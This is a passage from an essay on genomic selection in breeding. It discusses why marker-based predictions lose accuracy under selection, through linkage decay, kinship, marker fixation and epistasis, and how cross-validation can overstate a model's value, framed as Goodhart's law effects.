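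In the same calculation, the slope of true values on predictions stays at 1 if the breeder selects on the predictions, but falls to 0.76 after one round of selection on true values. Selecting on predictions can therefore make them less accurate without making them too spread out.

### Recombination and kinship

Recombination had little effect on accuracy over this many generations. Müller and colleagues tested this with a reference population that shared no parents with the candidates, so that only old associations from the common ancestral population could help prediction. Accuracy was low from the start but hardly declined when parents were chosen at random. This fits the slow decay of linkage between close neighbors. In the early simulation by Meuwissen and colleagues, which also had no selection, accuracy fell only moderately, from 0.84 to 0.72 over five generations without new trait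 records, according to *Determining the stability of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values* (Hollifield, Lourenco and colleagues, 2021).

Accuracy that comes from kinship fades faster than accuracy that comes from linkage disequilibrium. Solberg, Sonesson and colleagues (2009), in *Persistence of accuracy of genome-wide breeding values over generations*, point out that a marker can get an effect just because superior parents carried it. Habier, Fernando and Garrick (2013), in *Genomic BLUP Decoded*, isolated this source of accuracy by simulating causal loci on different chromosomes from all the markers, so that no marker was linked to a causal locus. The predictions still had some accuracy for animals with relatives in the reference population. Habier and coworkers had already separated the two sources of accuracy in 2007.

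According to *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*, the study of layer chickens, the accuracy of predictions from family trees should fall to √0.5, or about 71%, of its previous value each generation, leaving about a third after three generations. Selection speeds this up. When Müller and colleagues predicted from family trees alone, accuracy started at about 0.5 with four parent lines and 0.6 with 16. It reached zero within a few cycles when parents were selected on either predictions or true values, but took more than ten cycles when parents were chosen at random.

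The reason is that kinship helps to rank candidates only if some are more closely related than others to the best recorded plants. A breeder who selects on family information keeps choosing from the same few families, and soon all the candidates have much the same relatives. Selection on true values caused less inbreeding, because two plants can be equally good without being closely related, but it also reduced the population's genetic diversity.

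Markers delay the problem because they reveal differences within families, so the breeder relies less on choosing whole families. A larger reference population helps for the same reason. The drop after the first cycle was smaller with 1,000 recorded plants than with 250.

Besides older linkage disequilibrium and kinship, accuracy can come from the long stretches of chromosome that relatives inherit intact from recent parents. Markers and causal loci on the same stretch are inherited together until recombination separates them. Habier and colleagues found that accuracy from this source persisted less well than accuracy from older linkage disequilibrium. In Müller's maize the two persisted about equally well, possibly because populations with only a few parent lines contain few distinct versions of each stretch, so recombination mixes them less.

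### Markers that stop varying

Jannink's barley simulation gives evidence of damage that does depend on selecting with markers. It started from the DNA readings of 192 barley lines in a Minnesota breeding program. Jannink made 100 of the markers causal loci and hid them from the predictor. Each cycle, 20 of 200 candidates became parents. In some runs, parents were chosen by genomic predictions, which Jannink updated with new trait records every other season. In others, they were chosen by the plants' own trait records.

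A marker is fixed once every individual carries the same variant, and it then no longer affects the ranking. As markers close to the causal loci became fixed, the nearest markers that still varied were farther away, and recombination breaks their association with the causal loci sooner. Under ordinary genomic selection, the association between causal loci and their best markers began to weaken after about the eighth season and then weakened rapidly.

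Jannink compared this with a scheme that gave extra weight to favorable marker variants when they were rare. A rare favorable variant is easily lost, because its few carriers may rank low for other reasons. With the extra weight, marker associations began to decay several seasons later, and the decay remained mild. The rare variants also became more common, and a variant contributes more to genetic variance as its frequency rises toward one half. The weighted predictions were less accurate for about the first half of the 20 seasons and more accurate after that.

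Weighting increased the final gain by 14% to 28%, depending on the setting, and reduced gain only slightly in the early cycles. These figures may overstate the benefit, because rare causal variants had larger effects in this simulation. When Jannink drew the effects independently of frequency, the advantage was 10% to 15%.

Some fixation is unavoidable in any small group of parents, so Jannink divided the rate of marker fixation by the rate of inbreeding. This ratio settled at about 1.7 when breeders selected on trait records. It was higher under ordinary genomic selection and, in the later seasons, lower under the weighted scheme. Ordinary genomic selection therefore fixed markers faster than expected from inbreeding alone. Jannink also thought that genomic selection may inevitably lose favorable variants that are only weakly associated with any marker, because these variants add little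 to their carriers' predicted values.

This qualifies the maize result, where accuracy fell at similar rates whether or not the breeder used the predictor. Selecting on markers can do its own harm even if the total loss looks about the same. The barley comparison is not exactly equivalent, though, because Jannink compared marker selection with selection on noisy trait records rather than on true breeding values.

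### Pigs and laying hens

Accuracy also falls in commercial breeders' data. Hollifield and colleagues analyzed pigs born between 2008 and 2020 at Smithfield Premium Genetics, an American breeding company. They hid the records of later generations and estimated accuracy with Legarra and Reverter's method, which compares early and later predictions. In the first generation after the reference data, average accuracy was 0.69 for a growth trait and 0.46 for a fitness trait related to litter size and survival. By generation 9, the two accuracies had fallen by 0.13 and 0.19, respectively.

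*Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* (Viana, da Silva and Lopes, 2025) restates these losses as 19% and 41% over nine generations. The percentages are right, but no prediction reached more than five generations ahead, because even the earliest reference data ran up to generation 4 and the last generation tested was generation 9. In the longest series of predictions, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.42 for growth and from 0.46 to 0.22 for fitness.

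The growth predictor held up better than the fitness predictor, even though the company had selected directly and heavily for growth and only indirectly for fitness. The growth predictor probably lasted better because it was based on about six times as many records and growth had a heritability of 0.21, against 0.06 for fitness. Hollifield and colleagues argue that a pig population contains only about 5,000 independent chromosome segments, and that a breeder with enough records to estimate their effects well should see little decline. Data from US Holsteins support this view. For milk production traits, the reliability of predictions two generations ahead was 90% of that one generation ahead, a fall in accuracy of only about 5%.

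The pigs' predictions also became more exaggerated. In the longest series, the slope fell from 0.84 to 0.66 for growth and from 0.63 to 0.21 for fitness. The researchers created the outdated predictors afterwards by hiding records, so no breeder had selected on them. The company chose its parents using the information available at the time, so the pigs are closer to the maize runs selected on true values than to those selected on an old predictor. The pig data are evidence that predictors go out of date in a selected herd, but not of what happens when breeders keep using an outdated one.

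In laying hens, the number of causal loci behind a trait seems to affect how accurate predictions are after several generations. The researchers in the layer chicken study estimated the share of markers that had no effect on each trait. For the four traits with the highest share, which presumably depend on few loci, one Bayesian method still had an average accuracy of 0.52 after five generations, compared with 0.23 for the four traits with the lowest share.

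*Mixture models detect large effect QTL better than GBLUP* examined a hen trait with one causal locus of large effect, using a reference population of 295 birds. Seven generations later, models that let most markers have no effect still explained 10% of the variation in the trait, while models that gave every marker an effect explained 4%. The first group probably held up better because they concentrated on markers close to the causal locus, whose associations with it decay slowly and depend less on kinship.

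### What retraining restores

Retraining means estimating the marker effects again with trait records from recent animals. In the herd where every chromosome now carries T, a retrained model would give that marker no effect. If another marker still varies and is associated with the remaining difference at the causal locus, the model can use it instead. New records also bring close relatives of the candidates into the reference population, which restores the accuracy that came from kinship.

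In the layer chickens, average accuracy was 0.43 in the first generation after the reference data and 0.33 in the second. When the researchers added one more generation of records and retrained, accuracy in the second generation rose to 0.49. This is higher than the original 0.43 partly because there was more data, as well as newer data. The study recommends retraining every generation, and cites a simulation by the geneticists Anna Sonesson and Theo Meuwissen in which selection had little effect on accuracy as long as this was done.

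In Jannink's simulated barley, accuracy was higher and inbreeding lower in seasons when the model had been updated with new trait records. An outdated model relies more on family averages and distinguishes less well between members of the same family, so the breeder is more likely to choose several close relatives. The resulting inbreeding reduces the genetic variance available to later models.

Viana and colleagues simulated seven cycles of selection for feed efficiency in broiler chickens to measure how much genetic gain a breeder loses by never updating the prediction model. Their standard scheme recorded the trait in 20% of birds each generation and retrained the model. Relying only on the records of the original parents reduced the total genetic gain by 8.9% in a population with high linkage disequilibrium and by 55.0% in one with low linkage disequilibrium. Few records were enough to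 avoid most of this loss. In the first population, recording 10% of the birds instead of 20% reduced the gain by only 1.6%.

Older records add less to accuracy than recent ones. For the pigs, two or three generations of data gave about as much accuracy as the full history. *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens* reports that trait records from relatives more than four generations back did not improve predictions across traits. *A study of Genomic Prediction across Generations of Two Korean Pig Populations* (Cuyabano, Wackel and colleagues, 2019) likewise concludes that breeders must continually add new animals but may not need to keep all the old ones.

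Retraining can't bring back a favorable variant that selection has removed from the herd, or make up for lost variance. New trait records work because they measure the goal again, with some noise, in the population that selection has produced.

### Selecting a chromosome and editing a marker

The maize result points mainly to extremal Goodhart under the sorting test, because selection moved the population to variant frequencies and associations unlike those of the plants that supplied the marker effects. The failure was gradual, and the trait kept improving for many cycles. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from lost variance rather than a worse predictor, but Müller and colleagues do not separate the two. The slow decline when parents were chosen at random is not a Goodhart effect.

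Regressional Goodhart also occurs here, as it does in any selection on an imperfect predictor. Jannink found that genomic selection fixes markers unusually fast, which suggests that selecting on the predictor itself does some further damage, but these experiments don't show that this damage accounts for most of the loss.

None of this is strictly causal failure, because selection doesn't change the DNA itself. In the example, the selected T chromosomes carried the whole segment around the marker, so keeping them raised milk yield as well as the score.

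Now suppose the breeder instead edits every C at the marker into a T in the original herd, leaving the rest of the DNA alone. The average prediction again rises by 30 kg per chromosome. But the favorable variant is still on only 50% of chromosomes, and the cows give no more milk than before, even if the predictor was perfectly up to date the day before the edit.

Editing the marker in some of the herd would also make it a worse predictor for the rest. If the breeder edits half the C chromosomes to T, 75% of all chromosomes carry T, but only 60% of those have the favorable variant, compared with 80% before. Among the remaining C chromosomes, the share is still 20%. A model retrained on new milk records would lower the estimated effect of T from 60 kg to 40 kg. It would still score the edited chromosomes too high and the original T chromosomes too low, because both carry the same marker.

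If the breeder instead edits the causal locus, adding the favorable variant to every chromosome that lacks it, milk yield rises by 50 kg for each chromosome edited, while the old marker score does not change. Viana and colleagues cite a simulation of chicken breeding in which genetic gain grew with the number of genes edited.

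## Fifty simulated generations in which genes interact

In the herd where the breeder edited DNA, the favorable variant at the causal locus added 100 kg of milk regardless of the cow's other genes. Müller and colleagues made a similar assumption about their 1,000 causal loci in maize. If real genes behaved this way, a predictor based on the causal loci themselves, with good estimates of their effects, would stay accurate, because recombination could not separate it from what it was supposed to track.

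But genes interact, so a variant that speeds up one step of a biochemical pathway may do little for an animal in which the next step is slow. Dominance is an interaction between the two copies of a gene, and epistasis is an interaction between different loci. Either can change a variant's substitution effect as the herd's genetic makeup changes.

### A variant whose effect changes sign

Take two causal loci, and call the frequencies of the variants of interest p₁ and p₂, with q₁ = 1 − p₁ and q₂ = 1 − p₂. If the two variants occur independently, the substitution effect of the first is

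α₁ = a₁ + (q₁ − p₁)d₁ + (p₂ − q₂)aa₁₂

where a₁ is the first variant's own effect, d₁ is its dominance effect and aa₁₂ is the interaction between the loci. Legarra, Garcia-Baccino and colleagues (2021), in *The correlation of substitution effects across populations and generations*, take this formula from earlier work by the geneticist Christian Fuerst and coworkers.

Suppose that a₁ is 10 kg of milk, d₁ is zero and aa₁₂ is −20 kg. Each copy of the first variant then adds 30 kg in a cow without the second variant, adds 10 kg in a cow with one copy of the second, and subtracts 10 kg in a cow with two. These three effects stay fixed, but their average depends on how common the second variant is. When its frequency is 0.2, 64% of cows lack it, 32% have one copy and 4% have two, so the first variant's average effect is +22 kg. At a frequency of 0.8 the shares are reversed and the average is −2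 kg, having changed sign at 0.75.

The breeder's selection can cause this shift. If the second variant has an own effect of 30 kg, its substitution effect lies between 10 and 50 kg at any frequency of the first variant, so selection keeps making it more common. A predictor fitted at the start, using error-free genotypes at both loci, adds 22 kg for each copy of the first variant. It still adds 22 kg after the second variant's frequency has passed 0.75, when each further copy of the first variant lowers the herd's average yield.

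### Five ways of choosing parents

To see how much this matters with thousands of loci, Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2022), in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, simulated a livestock population for 50 generations. In each generation, the best 100 males and 100 females out of 1,000 animals became parents. The trait started with 2,000 causal loci, and new mutations added more over time. They compared three genetic models: one in which effects only add up, one that also includes dominance, and one that includes both dominance and epistasis.

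Nobody knows the full network of gene interactions in cattle or pigs, so the simulation used the pattern found in yeast, where geneticists have studied these interactions most closely. About 90% of the loci interacted with at least one other. Most had few partners, and a few had many.

They chose parents in five ways: at random, by the animal's own trait record, by a prediction from records and family trees, and by genomic predictions with or without the animal's own record. They repeated every combination 20 times. Unlike Müller and colleagues, they refitted the predictors each generation, using records from the latest few generations.

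Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2023) give the total gains in a companion paper on the same simulations. The table shows gains in genetic standard deviations of the starting population. Its last column shows the correlation between loci's substitution effects before selection and after 50 generations, for loci that still varied.

| Parents chosen by | Gain, additive genes | Gain, interacting genes | Genetic variance lost, interacting genes | Correlation of effects, interacting genes |
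|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0% | 0.95 |
| Own trait record | 27.31 | 20.87 | 56% | 0.65 |
| Family tree and records | 27.02 | 18.76 | 74% | 0.51 |
| Genomic prediction, no own record | 25.25 | 16.79 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Genomic prediction with own record | 29.37 | 20.21 | 76% | 0.45 |

Chance alone barely changed the substitution effects over 50 generations, but selection changed them a great deal and reversed their sign at some loci. Most of this change came from epistasis, since with dominance but no epistasis the correlation stayed at about 0.94 under every method. The change was gradual. After ten generations of selection on genomic or family-tree predictions, the correlation was still about 0.90.

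The problem is worse for a breeder than a correlation of 0.90 suggests. Wientjes and colleagues recomputed the true breeding values of the animals in generation 50 using substitution effects from earlier generations. When parents had been selected on genomic predictions that included their own records, the original and recomputed values correlated at 0.95 for effects one generation old, 0.91 for two and 0.87 for three. These correlations are the highest accuracy possible with effects that old. Even a predictor with the exact effect of every causal locus from three generations earlier could have had an accuracy of at most 0.87. When parents were chosen at random, the correlation was 0.99 in all three comparisons.

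The breeding values changed faster than the list of effects, which correlated above 0.99 from one generation to the next. The researchers think this is because the effects changed most at loci with large effects or common variants, which contribute most to the differences between animals. They report the comparison only for generation 50, when selection had removed about three quarters of the genetic variance, so the decline may be slower in a herd that has just begun genomic selection.

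### How selection on trait records caught up

Genomic selection with own records was ahead in the early generations under all three genetic models. Without epistasis, it stayed ahead to the end. With epistasis, selection on the animals' own records alone overtook it after about 45 generations. This is surprising because selection on own records alone uses so little information, and its accuracy in the first generation was about 0.5, against 0.72 for genomic selection.

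Wientjes and colleagues attribute the crossover mainly to lost genetic variance. Selection on own records kept 44% of the variance, and genomic selection kept 24%. According to the 2023 paper, genomic selection also fixed about five times as many unfavorable variants, largely through hitchhiking, in which a harmful variant becomes common because it lies close to a beneficial one. The shifting effects also contributed to the crossover by making older records less informative. Accuracy fell fastest in the runs with epistasis, especially under genomic selection, and by generation 50 the two methods were about equally accurate.

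The result is also fragile. Selection on trait records finished 0.66 standard deviations ahead, with a standard error of about 0.27 on each of the two gains. When the researchers added a dominance term to the genomic model, its total gain became about equal to that from trait records. They also measured progress per generation rather than per year, although genomic selection can shorten generations considerably in dairy cattle. Their simulated genome was about a third of the usual livestock size, and the population lost variance faster than real ones do. The simulation therefore doesn't establish that trait records beat genomic predictions in the long run, though its finding that substitution effects change is sturdier.

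Epistasis made old predictions less reliable, but it also preserved some variation for later selection. Because the direction of selection at a locus could change over time, variant frequencies moved about 15% less on average than in the additive runs, and fewer loci became fixed. Under genomic selection, the correlation between starting and final frequencies was about 0.28 with epistasis and 0.10 without it.

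### From two loci to a whole genome

The two-locus formula is of little use for a real trait, because nobody can list all the interactions. Legarra and colleagues avoid having to list them. They treat the population's average for the trait, μ, as some unknown function of all the variant frequencies. The substitution effect at locus i is half the slope of that function:

α_i = ½ ∂μ/∂p_i

The factor of one half is there because each animal carries two copies. Interactions appear as curvature, meaning that the slope at one locus changes as frequencies change elsewhere. A first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope in a straight line from its starting value, gives the effect in a second population:

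α_i′ ≈ α_i − 2ε_i d_i* + 2 Σ_j ε_j (αα)_ij

Here ε is the difference in frequency between the two populations at each locus, d_i* is the dominance deviation at locus i, and (αα)_ij is the interaction between loci i and j. In the milk example, the second variant's frequency rises by 0.6 and the interaction is −20 kg, so the first variant's effect changes by 2 × 0.6 × (−20) = −24 kg, from +22 kg to −2 kg. The approximation is exact here because the example has only one pairwise interaction and no dominance.

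With many loci, the interaction terms act like random changes added to the original effects. If these changes are unrelated to the original effects, and dominance is small enough to ignore, the correlation of substitution effects between the two populations is

r ≈ √[σ²_A / (σ²_A + 8σ²_AA F_ST/(1 − F_ST))]

where σ²_A is the additive variance (the variance in breeding values) and σ²_AA is the variance due to interactions between pairs of loci. F_ST measures how far the variant frequencies of two populations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if the populations have no variants in common. The Holstein and Jersey cattle breeds have an F_ST of about 0.06, and the Landrace and Yorkshire pig breeds about 0.16. With an F_ST of 0.1 and an interaction variance of 0.3 times the additive variance, r is about 0.89.

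The same reasoning applies to generations t₁ and t₂ of one herd. If inbreeding rises by ΔF per generation,

r ≈ √[1 − 4(t₂ − t₁)ΔF σ²_AA/σ²_A]

At 0.01 per generation, a typical upper value for livestock, and with the same interaction variance as before, r is about 0.94 after ten generations. Using published variance estimates, Legarra and colleagues estimated r over ten generations at 0.93 to 0.96 for litter size in pigs and 0.78 to 0.87 for milk yield in cattle. The cattle figures depend on an unusually high estimate of interaction variance. They conclude that breeders would need to keep collecting records and re-estimating effects even if their predictors used the causal loci.

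Their theory assumes that allele frequencies drift by chance, so it is optimistic for a herd under selection. In *The Impact of Non-additive Effects on the Genetic Correlation Between Populations*, Duenk, Bijma and colleagues (2019) split a simulated population in two, bred both halves for 50 generations, and computed the breeding values of the same animals with each half's substitution effects. With purely additive genes, the correlation between the two sets of values was always 1. With interacting genes, it was 0.99 or higher when both halves drifted. When the researchers selected one half on its own trait records, the correlation fell to between 0.65 and 0.94 for modest interactions, depending on the type of interaction, and could fall to 0.45 at levels of epistasis they considered realistic.

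Under selection, the variant frequencies of the two halves differed by about 0.20 on average, compared with 0.05 under drift. The breeder in this simulation used no predictor.

### A known mutation in three breeds

*DGAT1* is one of the few cattle genes in which geneticists have identified a causal mutation with a large effect on milk. Legarra and colleagues cite estimates of one variant's substitution effect in three breeds: −611 kg of milk in the Montbéliarde, −142 kg in the Normande and −351 kg in the Holstein. The trait's genetic standard deviation is about 600 kg. A predictor that used this mutation directly, with its effect estimated from Montbéliarde records, would predict a loss more than four times too large in Normande cows.

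Some of the difference may come from the breeds' environments, since farmers keep and feed them differently. But there is separate evidence from German Holsteins that *DGAT1* interacts with other genes. In fruit flies, the estimated effects of inserted DNA have changed sign depending on the genetic background. The *DGAT1* figures compare breeds rather than generations, so they are evidence that a causal variant's effect depends on its background, but they don't show how quickly selection changes that effect.

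In *Influence of epistasis on response to genomic selection using complete sequence data*, Forneris, Vitezica and colleagues (2017) tried fitting the interactions as well, in simulated fruit flies based on real DNA sequences. They arranged 400 causal loci in interacting pairs and selected for seven generations, updating the predictions each time. Including interactions in the model helped only in the medium term. When they gave an additive model only the causal loci instead of the full sequence, selection for a higher trait value gained about 20% more in the first few generations and about 2% more after that. For a lower value, the advantage was about 24%.

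These conditions left little room for improvement, because the candidates had their own trait records and heritability was high. The simulation also does not test an outdated predictor, since new records kept correcting the estimated effects.

### The case that most genetic variance is additive

Many geneticists would doubt that any of this matters much in practice. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) reviewed estimates from animals, plants and humans and found that additive variance usually makes up over half of all genetic variance, and often nearly all of it. In its twin data, which covered 86 human traits, the average correlation was 0.58 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins. Fraternal twins share half as much additive variance as identical twins, but less than half as much of the variance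 from interactions. The exact halving therefore suggests that the genetic variance is mainly additive, unless shared upbringing happens to hide the interactions.

They also explained why interacting genes can produce mostly additive variance. Most variants are either rare or very common. When two variants interact and one is rare, nearly every animal has the same genotype at that locus, so the other variant has nearly the same effect in all of them. In one of their models, two loci affect the trait only in combination, yet 88% of the genetic variance is additive when both variants have a frequency of 0.1. The share drops to 43% at 0.3 and to zero at 0.5.

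This is a good reason to expect an additive predictor to work well in the herd that supplied its data. But variance components describe one population at one set of frequencies, so they don't show whether the effects will stay the same. In the milk example, if both variants start at a frequency of 0.2, about 95% of the genetic variance is additive. A geneticist who estimated the variance components would find almost no evidence of interaction, yet the first variant's effect still changes sign once the second becomes common.

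The simulation by Wientjes and colleagues shows the same contrast on a larger scale. Epistasis accounted for 49% of the variation at the level of gene action but only 5% of the statistical genetic variance. Yet after 50 generations of genomic selection, the substitution effects had a correlation of only about 0.45 with their starting values. Viana and colleagues likewise found that interactions among half the genes reduced the efficacy of genomic selection by 4% to 46%, although epistasis was only about 1% to 3.5% of the total genetic variance. The exception was dominant epistasis, which increased efficacy by 16%.

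Selection also undermines the condition the explanation depends on. Successful selection makes a rare favorable variant common, and on the way the variant passes through the middle frequencies, where interactions account for the largest share of variance. Hill and colleagues did consider selection, and in most of their cases well over half the variance remained additive. Their argument is strongest over the next generation or two, which is also when a breeder who keeps collecting records needs the predictor to stay accurate.

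### What commercial pigs show

No one can compute true substitution effects in a working herd, but breeders can check whether other genetic quantities have changed. One is the genetic correlation between two traits, which is the correlation between animals' breeding values for them. Hidalgo, Tsuruta and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in genetic parameters for fitness and growth traits in pigs*, estimated it in a line from Smithfield Premium Genetics, which also supplied the pigs for Hollifield and colleagues. Between 2009–2011 and 2015–2018, growth's genetic correlation with a trait related to litter size went from −0.31 to −0.58, and its correlation with a measure of litter survival went from −0.27 to −0.45. The heritability of growth fell from 35% to 17%.

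Suppose a breeder selects only for growth and raises it by one genetic standard deviation. The litter trait should then fall by 0.31 standard deviations under the old figure and 0.58 under the new one. In *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity*, Misztal and Gowane (2025) warn that a selection index built on old figures may let important fitness traits decline. Recovery could be slow because these traits have low heritability.

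The pig results do not show that gene interaction was responsible. Hidalgo and colleagues point instead to associations that selection creates between loci, including those behind the Bulmer effect. The size of the change is also uncertain. When they left out the DNA data, the latest correlation between growth and the litter trait was −0.73 instead of −0.58. Misztal and Gowane agree that the Bulmer effect is probably the main reason for the lower heritability. They suspect that the genetic correlations changed because of a change in how animals divide their food energy between growth and other needs.

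In Holstein cows, for example, thinness was once genetically associated with a longer productive life. When yields were lower, fat cows were those that put energy into fat instead of milk. As yields rose, cows needed body fat to get through the months when they put more energy into milk than they can get from food, and thinness became genetically associated with a shorter productive life. A breeder who still treated thinness as a sign of a long productive life would have selected in the wrong direction.

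More direct evidence on variant frequencies and effects suggests slower change. Wientjes, Peeters and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in allele frequencies and genetic architecture due to selection*, followed two commercial pig lines from 2015 to 2021, or about four generations. Variant frequencies changed by up to 0.29 in one line and 0.35 in the other, but chance alone could have produced even the largest changes. Associations between markers and traits changed little from year to year. The researchers think that selection on an index of many traits spreads the pressure across the genome, which limits change at any one locus. The American Society of Animal Science (2024) summarizes a chicken study in which estimated marker effects changed over time under selection, although the genetic correlations showed no major change. Changes in linkage can also alter estimated marker effects, so this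 is only weak evidence of gene interaction.

The pig lines cover only four generations, and in the simulations the effects still correlated at about 0.90 after ten. The pig results therefore don't contradict the simulations, but they also don't support the idea that interactions quickly ruin a predictor in practice.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Extremal failure is the closest match among the four types of Goodhart effect, specifically the version that resembles fitting a straight line to part of a curve. The comparison is almost literal in terms of the Taylor expansion, because an additive predictor adds up slopes measured at the starting frequencies and leaves out the curvature. Its errors are small while the herd stays near those frequencies and grow as selection moves it away.

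The sorting test supports the same conclusion. Substitution effects hardly changed when breeders chose parents at random, but changed substantially when they selected on trait records without a predictor. Trait records are a noisy substitute for the true breeding values the test calls for, but neither simulation involved selection on a predictor's errors.

Genomic selection changed the effects more than selection on trait records did, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.65, for about the same total gain, so stronger selection pressure can't be the whole explanation. But selection on family trees and records, which used no markers, gave almost the same result as genomic selection, with a correlation of 0.51. Wientjes and colleagues had expected genomic selection to change the genetic basis of the trait faster than family-tree selection, and found the two comparable. Most of the additional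 change therefore probably doesn't come from anything specific to marker scores.

The failure is arguably also causal, because the breeder's choices made the second variant common, which changed the first variant's value. Under random mating, the old estimate would have stayed nearly correct. Over 50 generations, the breeder creates a population that did not exist at the start, although choosing parents is not an intervention in the strict sense.

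Garrabrant's check for causal failure cannot give an answer here, because it needs cases that already have a high score. After 50 generations of genomic selection, the average animal was about 20 genetic standard deviations above the starting population, and no animal in generation 0 came close to that level.

"Extremal" remains the better label because the predictor fails wherever the frequencies have changed, whatever the cause. The first variant would also be worth −2 kg if the second had reached 0.8 by chance or through crosses with another breed. The causal reading is still useful for planning, because a breeder's decisions affect how long the estimates stay accurate. If the breeder in the example stopped selecting for the second variant when it reached a frequency of 0.5, the first would still be worth 10 kg per copy.

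## Plant and cattle breeders who respond to the measure

Scoring a cow doesn't change her DNA, but people change their behavior when a score matters to them. Researchers want to publish high accuracies, and farmers want to own highly ranked cows. Daniel Runcie, a plant geneticist at the University of California, Davis, applied Goodhart's law to the researchers in a 2025 talk, *Goodhardt’s law and plant breeding*. He was concerned that focusing only on accuracy had led to many ways of raising accuracy that do not raise genetic gain.

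### Accuracy and genetic gain

The breeder's equation shows how the two can differ:

gain per year = i r σ_A / L

Selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations above average the chosen candidates are on whatever the breeder ranks them by. Accuracy is r, σ_A is the standard deviation of breeding values, and L is the generation interval in years.

If σ_A is 600 kg of milk and the breeder keeps the top 10% (i ≈ 1.75), the herd gains 147 kg a year with an accuracy of 0.7 and a generation interval of five years. Halving the interval to two and a half years raises the gain to 210 kg a year, even if accuracy falls to 0.5. *From family trials to genomic mate allocation*, a 2026 review of sugarcane breeding, identifies the length of the breeding cycle as that crop's main limitation. Better accuracy helps in sugarcane only if it comes early enough to affect which parents breeders use.

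Plant researchers usually estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They take lines that have both DNA readings and trait records, hide the records of perhaps a fifth, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden records. They repeat this with other random splits and average the results. The correlation between predictions and hidden records is called predictive ability. It understates accuracy because the records are noisy, so researchers often divide it by the square root of heritability.

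### Three uses of a prediction

Runcie developed the argument in a January 2026 preprint, *The use of cross-validation has overestimated the value of genomic selection*. Breeders can use genomic predictions to consider more candidates, to judge a fixed set of candidates more accurately, or to shorten the breeding cycle. Runcie argues that cross-validation is appropriate only for the first use and can be dramatically inaccurate for the other two. The invented examples below show how.

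Suppose a maize breeder has 200 lines in field trials and 800 untested lines from the same crosses. Cross-validation works well here, because a tested line with its records hidden is in the same position as an untested one. But selection intensity (i) rises slowly with the number of candidates. Choosing 20 lines from 1,000 instead of from 200 raises i from about 1.75 to 2.42. If trial records have an accuracy of 0.7 and genomic predictions 0.5, selecting from all 1,000 lines on predictions gains no more than selecting from the 200 on their records. Runcie considers higher intensity usually the least cost-effective way to increase genetic gain.

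A breeder who instead wants to judge the 200 tested lines better needs to know how much the markers add to the existing trial records. The same cross-validated accuracy can mean a small or large improvement, depending on how accurate those records already are. Suppose cross-validation gives an accuracy of 0.5. If the records alone have an accuracy of 0.8, combining them with an independent prediction raises the total only to 0.82, an improvement of 3%. If the records alone have an accuracy of 0.45, the total rises to 0.61, an improvement of 36%.

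A breeder who wants to save time crosses the best lines and selects among their offspring before any trial. Random cross-validation doesn't test a model for this use, because the hidden lines belong to the same generation and often the same families as the others. A model can do well in it just by separating good families from bad ones. If half the genetic variance lies between families, a model that predicts only each family's average has an accuracy of 0.71 overall but zero among the offspring of a single cross.

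Field data show a similar gap. *Genomic selection for seed yield enhances flax breeding efficiency* cites results from elite wheat nurseries, sets of lines that breeders test together. Predictive ability was 0.35 to 0.44 within nurseries but 0.05 to 0.15 across them. Moderately strict selection on the predictions still found a large proportion of the best lines. *Genomic selection in timothy (Phleum pratense L.)*, a 2026 study of a forage grass, also found much lower accuracy on independent families than in cross-validation. It recommends testing on independent families, but describes the remaining accuracy of 0.20 to 0.50 as high enough to speed up breeding.

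In sparse testing, a breeder grows each line at only a few of the trial sites and uses markers and the other lines' records to predict how it would do at the rest. One reader of Runcie's preprint argued that this is among the most promising uses of genomic prediction for commercial breeders, because it covers more environments for the same budget. Cross-validation suits sparse testing well, since the records it hides resemble the ones the breeder lacks. Runcie had excluded such designs because their goal is closer to predicting trait records than breeding values. Another reader thought that rapid genomic selection has a further drawback, because traits for which breeders have no prediction model may drift.

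### A validation scheme that picks the wrong model

Cross-validation can also mislead a researcher who only wants to know which of two models is better. Runcie and Cheng (2019), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Cross Validation with Multi-trait Genomic Prediction Methods*, simulated two traits using the real genetic relationships among 803 wheat lines. The first was the trait the breeder cared about, with a heritability of 0.2, and the second was a trait that might help predict it. One model used only the first trait, while another used both, including measurements of the second trait on the lines whose first-trait records the researchers had hidden.

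Such measurements raised true accuracy to about 0.6 when the two traits had a strong genetic correlation and the secondary trait had a heritability of 0.6. But two traits measured on the same plants also share the effects of weather, soil and accidents.

Suppose genes that make wheat taller also raise its yield, but wet ground makes plants grow tall and then fall over, which lowers yield. A tall line on wet ground gets a high predicted yield but a low recorded yield, so cross-validation counts the prediction as a mistake even if the line's genes are good.

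The error is easy to calculate if the breeder predicts yield from height alone. With both traits scaled to a variance of 1, their covariance is the sum of a genetic part, g, and a part from everything else, e. The covariance of height with the genetic value for yield is g, but its covariance with recorded yield is g + e. The simulation's settings include heritabilities of 0.2 for yield and 0.6 for height, a genetic correlation of 0.6 and a non-genetic correlation of −0.6, which make g 0.21 and e −0.34. The true accuracy is then 0.46, but validation against recorded yields, after the usual correction for heritability, gives −0.29. If the non-genetic correlation is +0.6 instead, validation gives 1.22, which is impossible for a correlation.

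Runcie and Cheng ran 500 simulations for each combination of settings. When the genetic and non-genetic correlations had opposite signs, the rate at which cross-validation picked the better model could fall below 10%, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

The researchers tried three remedies. The most reliable was to estimate the bias and subtract it, after which they rarely picked the right model less than half the time. Estimating the genetic correlation between predictions and records in the hidden group was less reliable, because splitting the data left too little to estimate it well. The third was to check each prediction against plants with the same or similar DNA that had grown separately. This worked well with clones, which plant breeders often have, but usually failed when the nearest relatives were used instead.

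Ordinary cross-validation remains valid if researchers measure the two traits on different plants, as in sparse testing. It is also valid if they don't use secondary measurements from the test plants, or if they want to predict the trait record itself. *Don’t Benchmark Phenomic Prediction Against Genomic Prediction Accuracy* extends the warning to models that predict traits from automated measurements of plants instead of DNA. Researchers often compare these models' cross-validated scores with those of DNA-based models, although the scores do not measure the same thing.

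### Whether the pursuit of accuracy has cost gain

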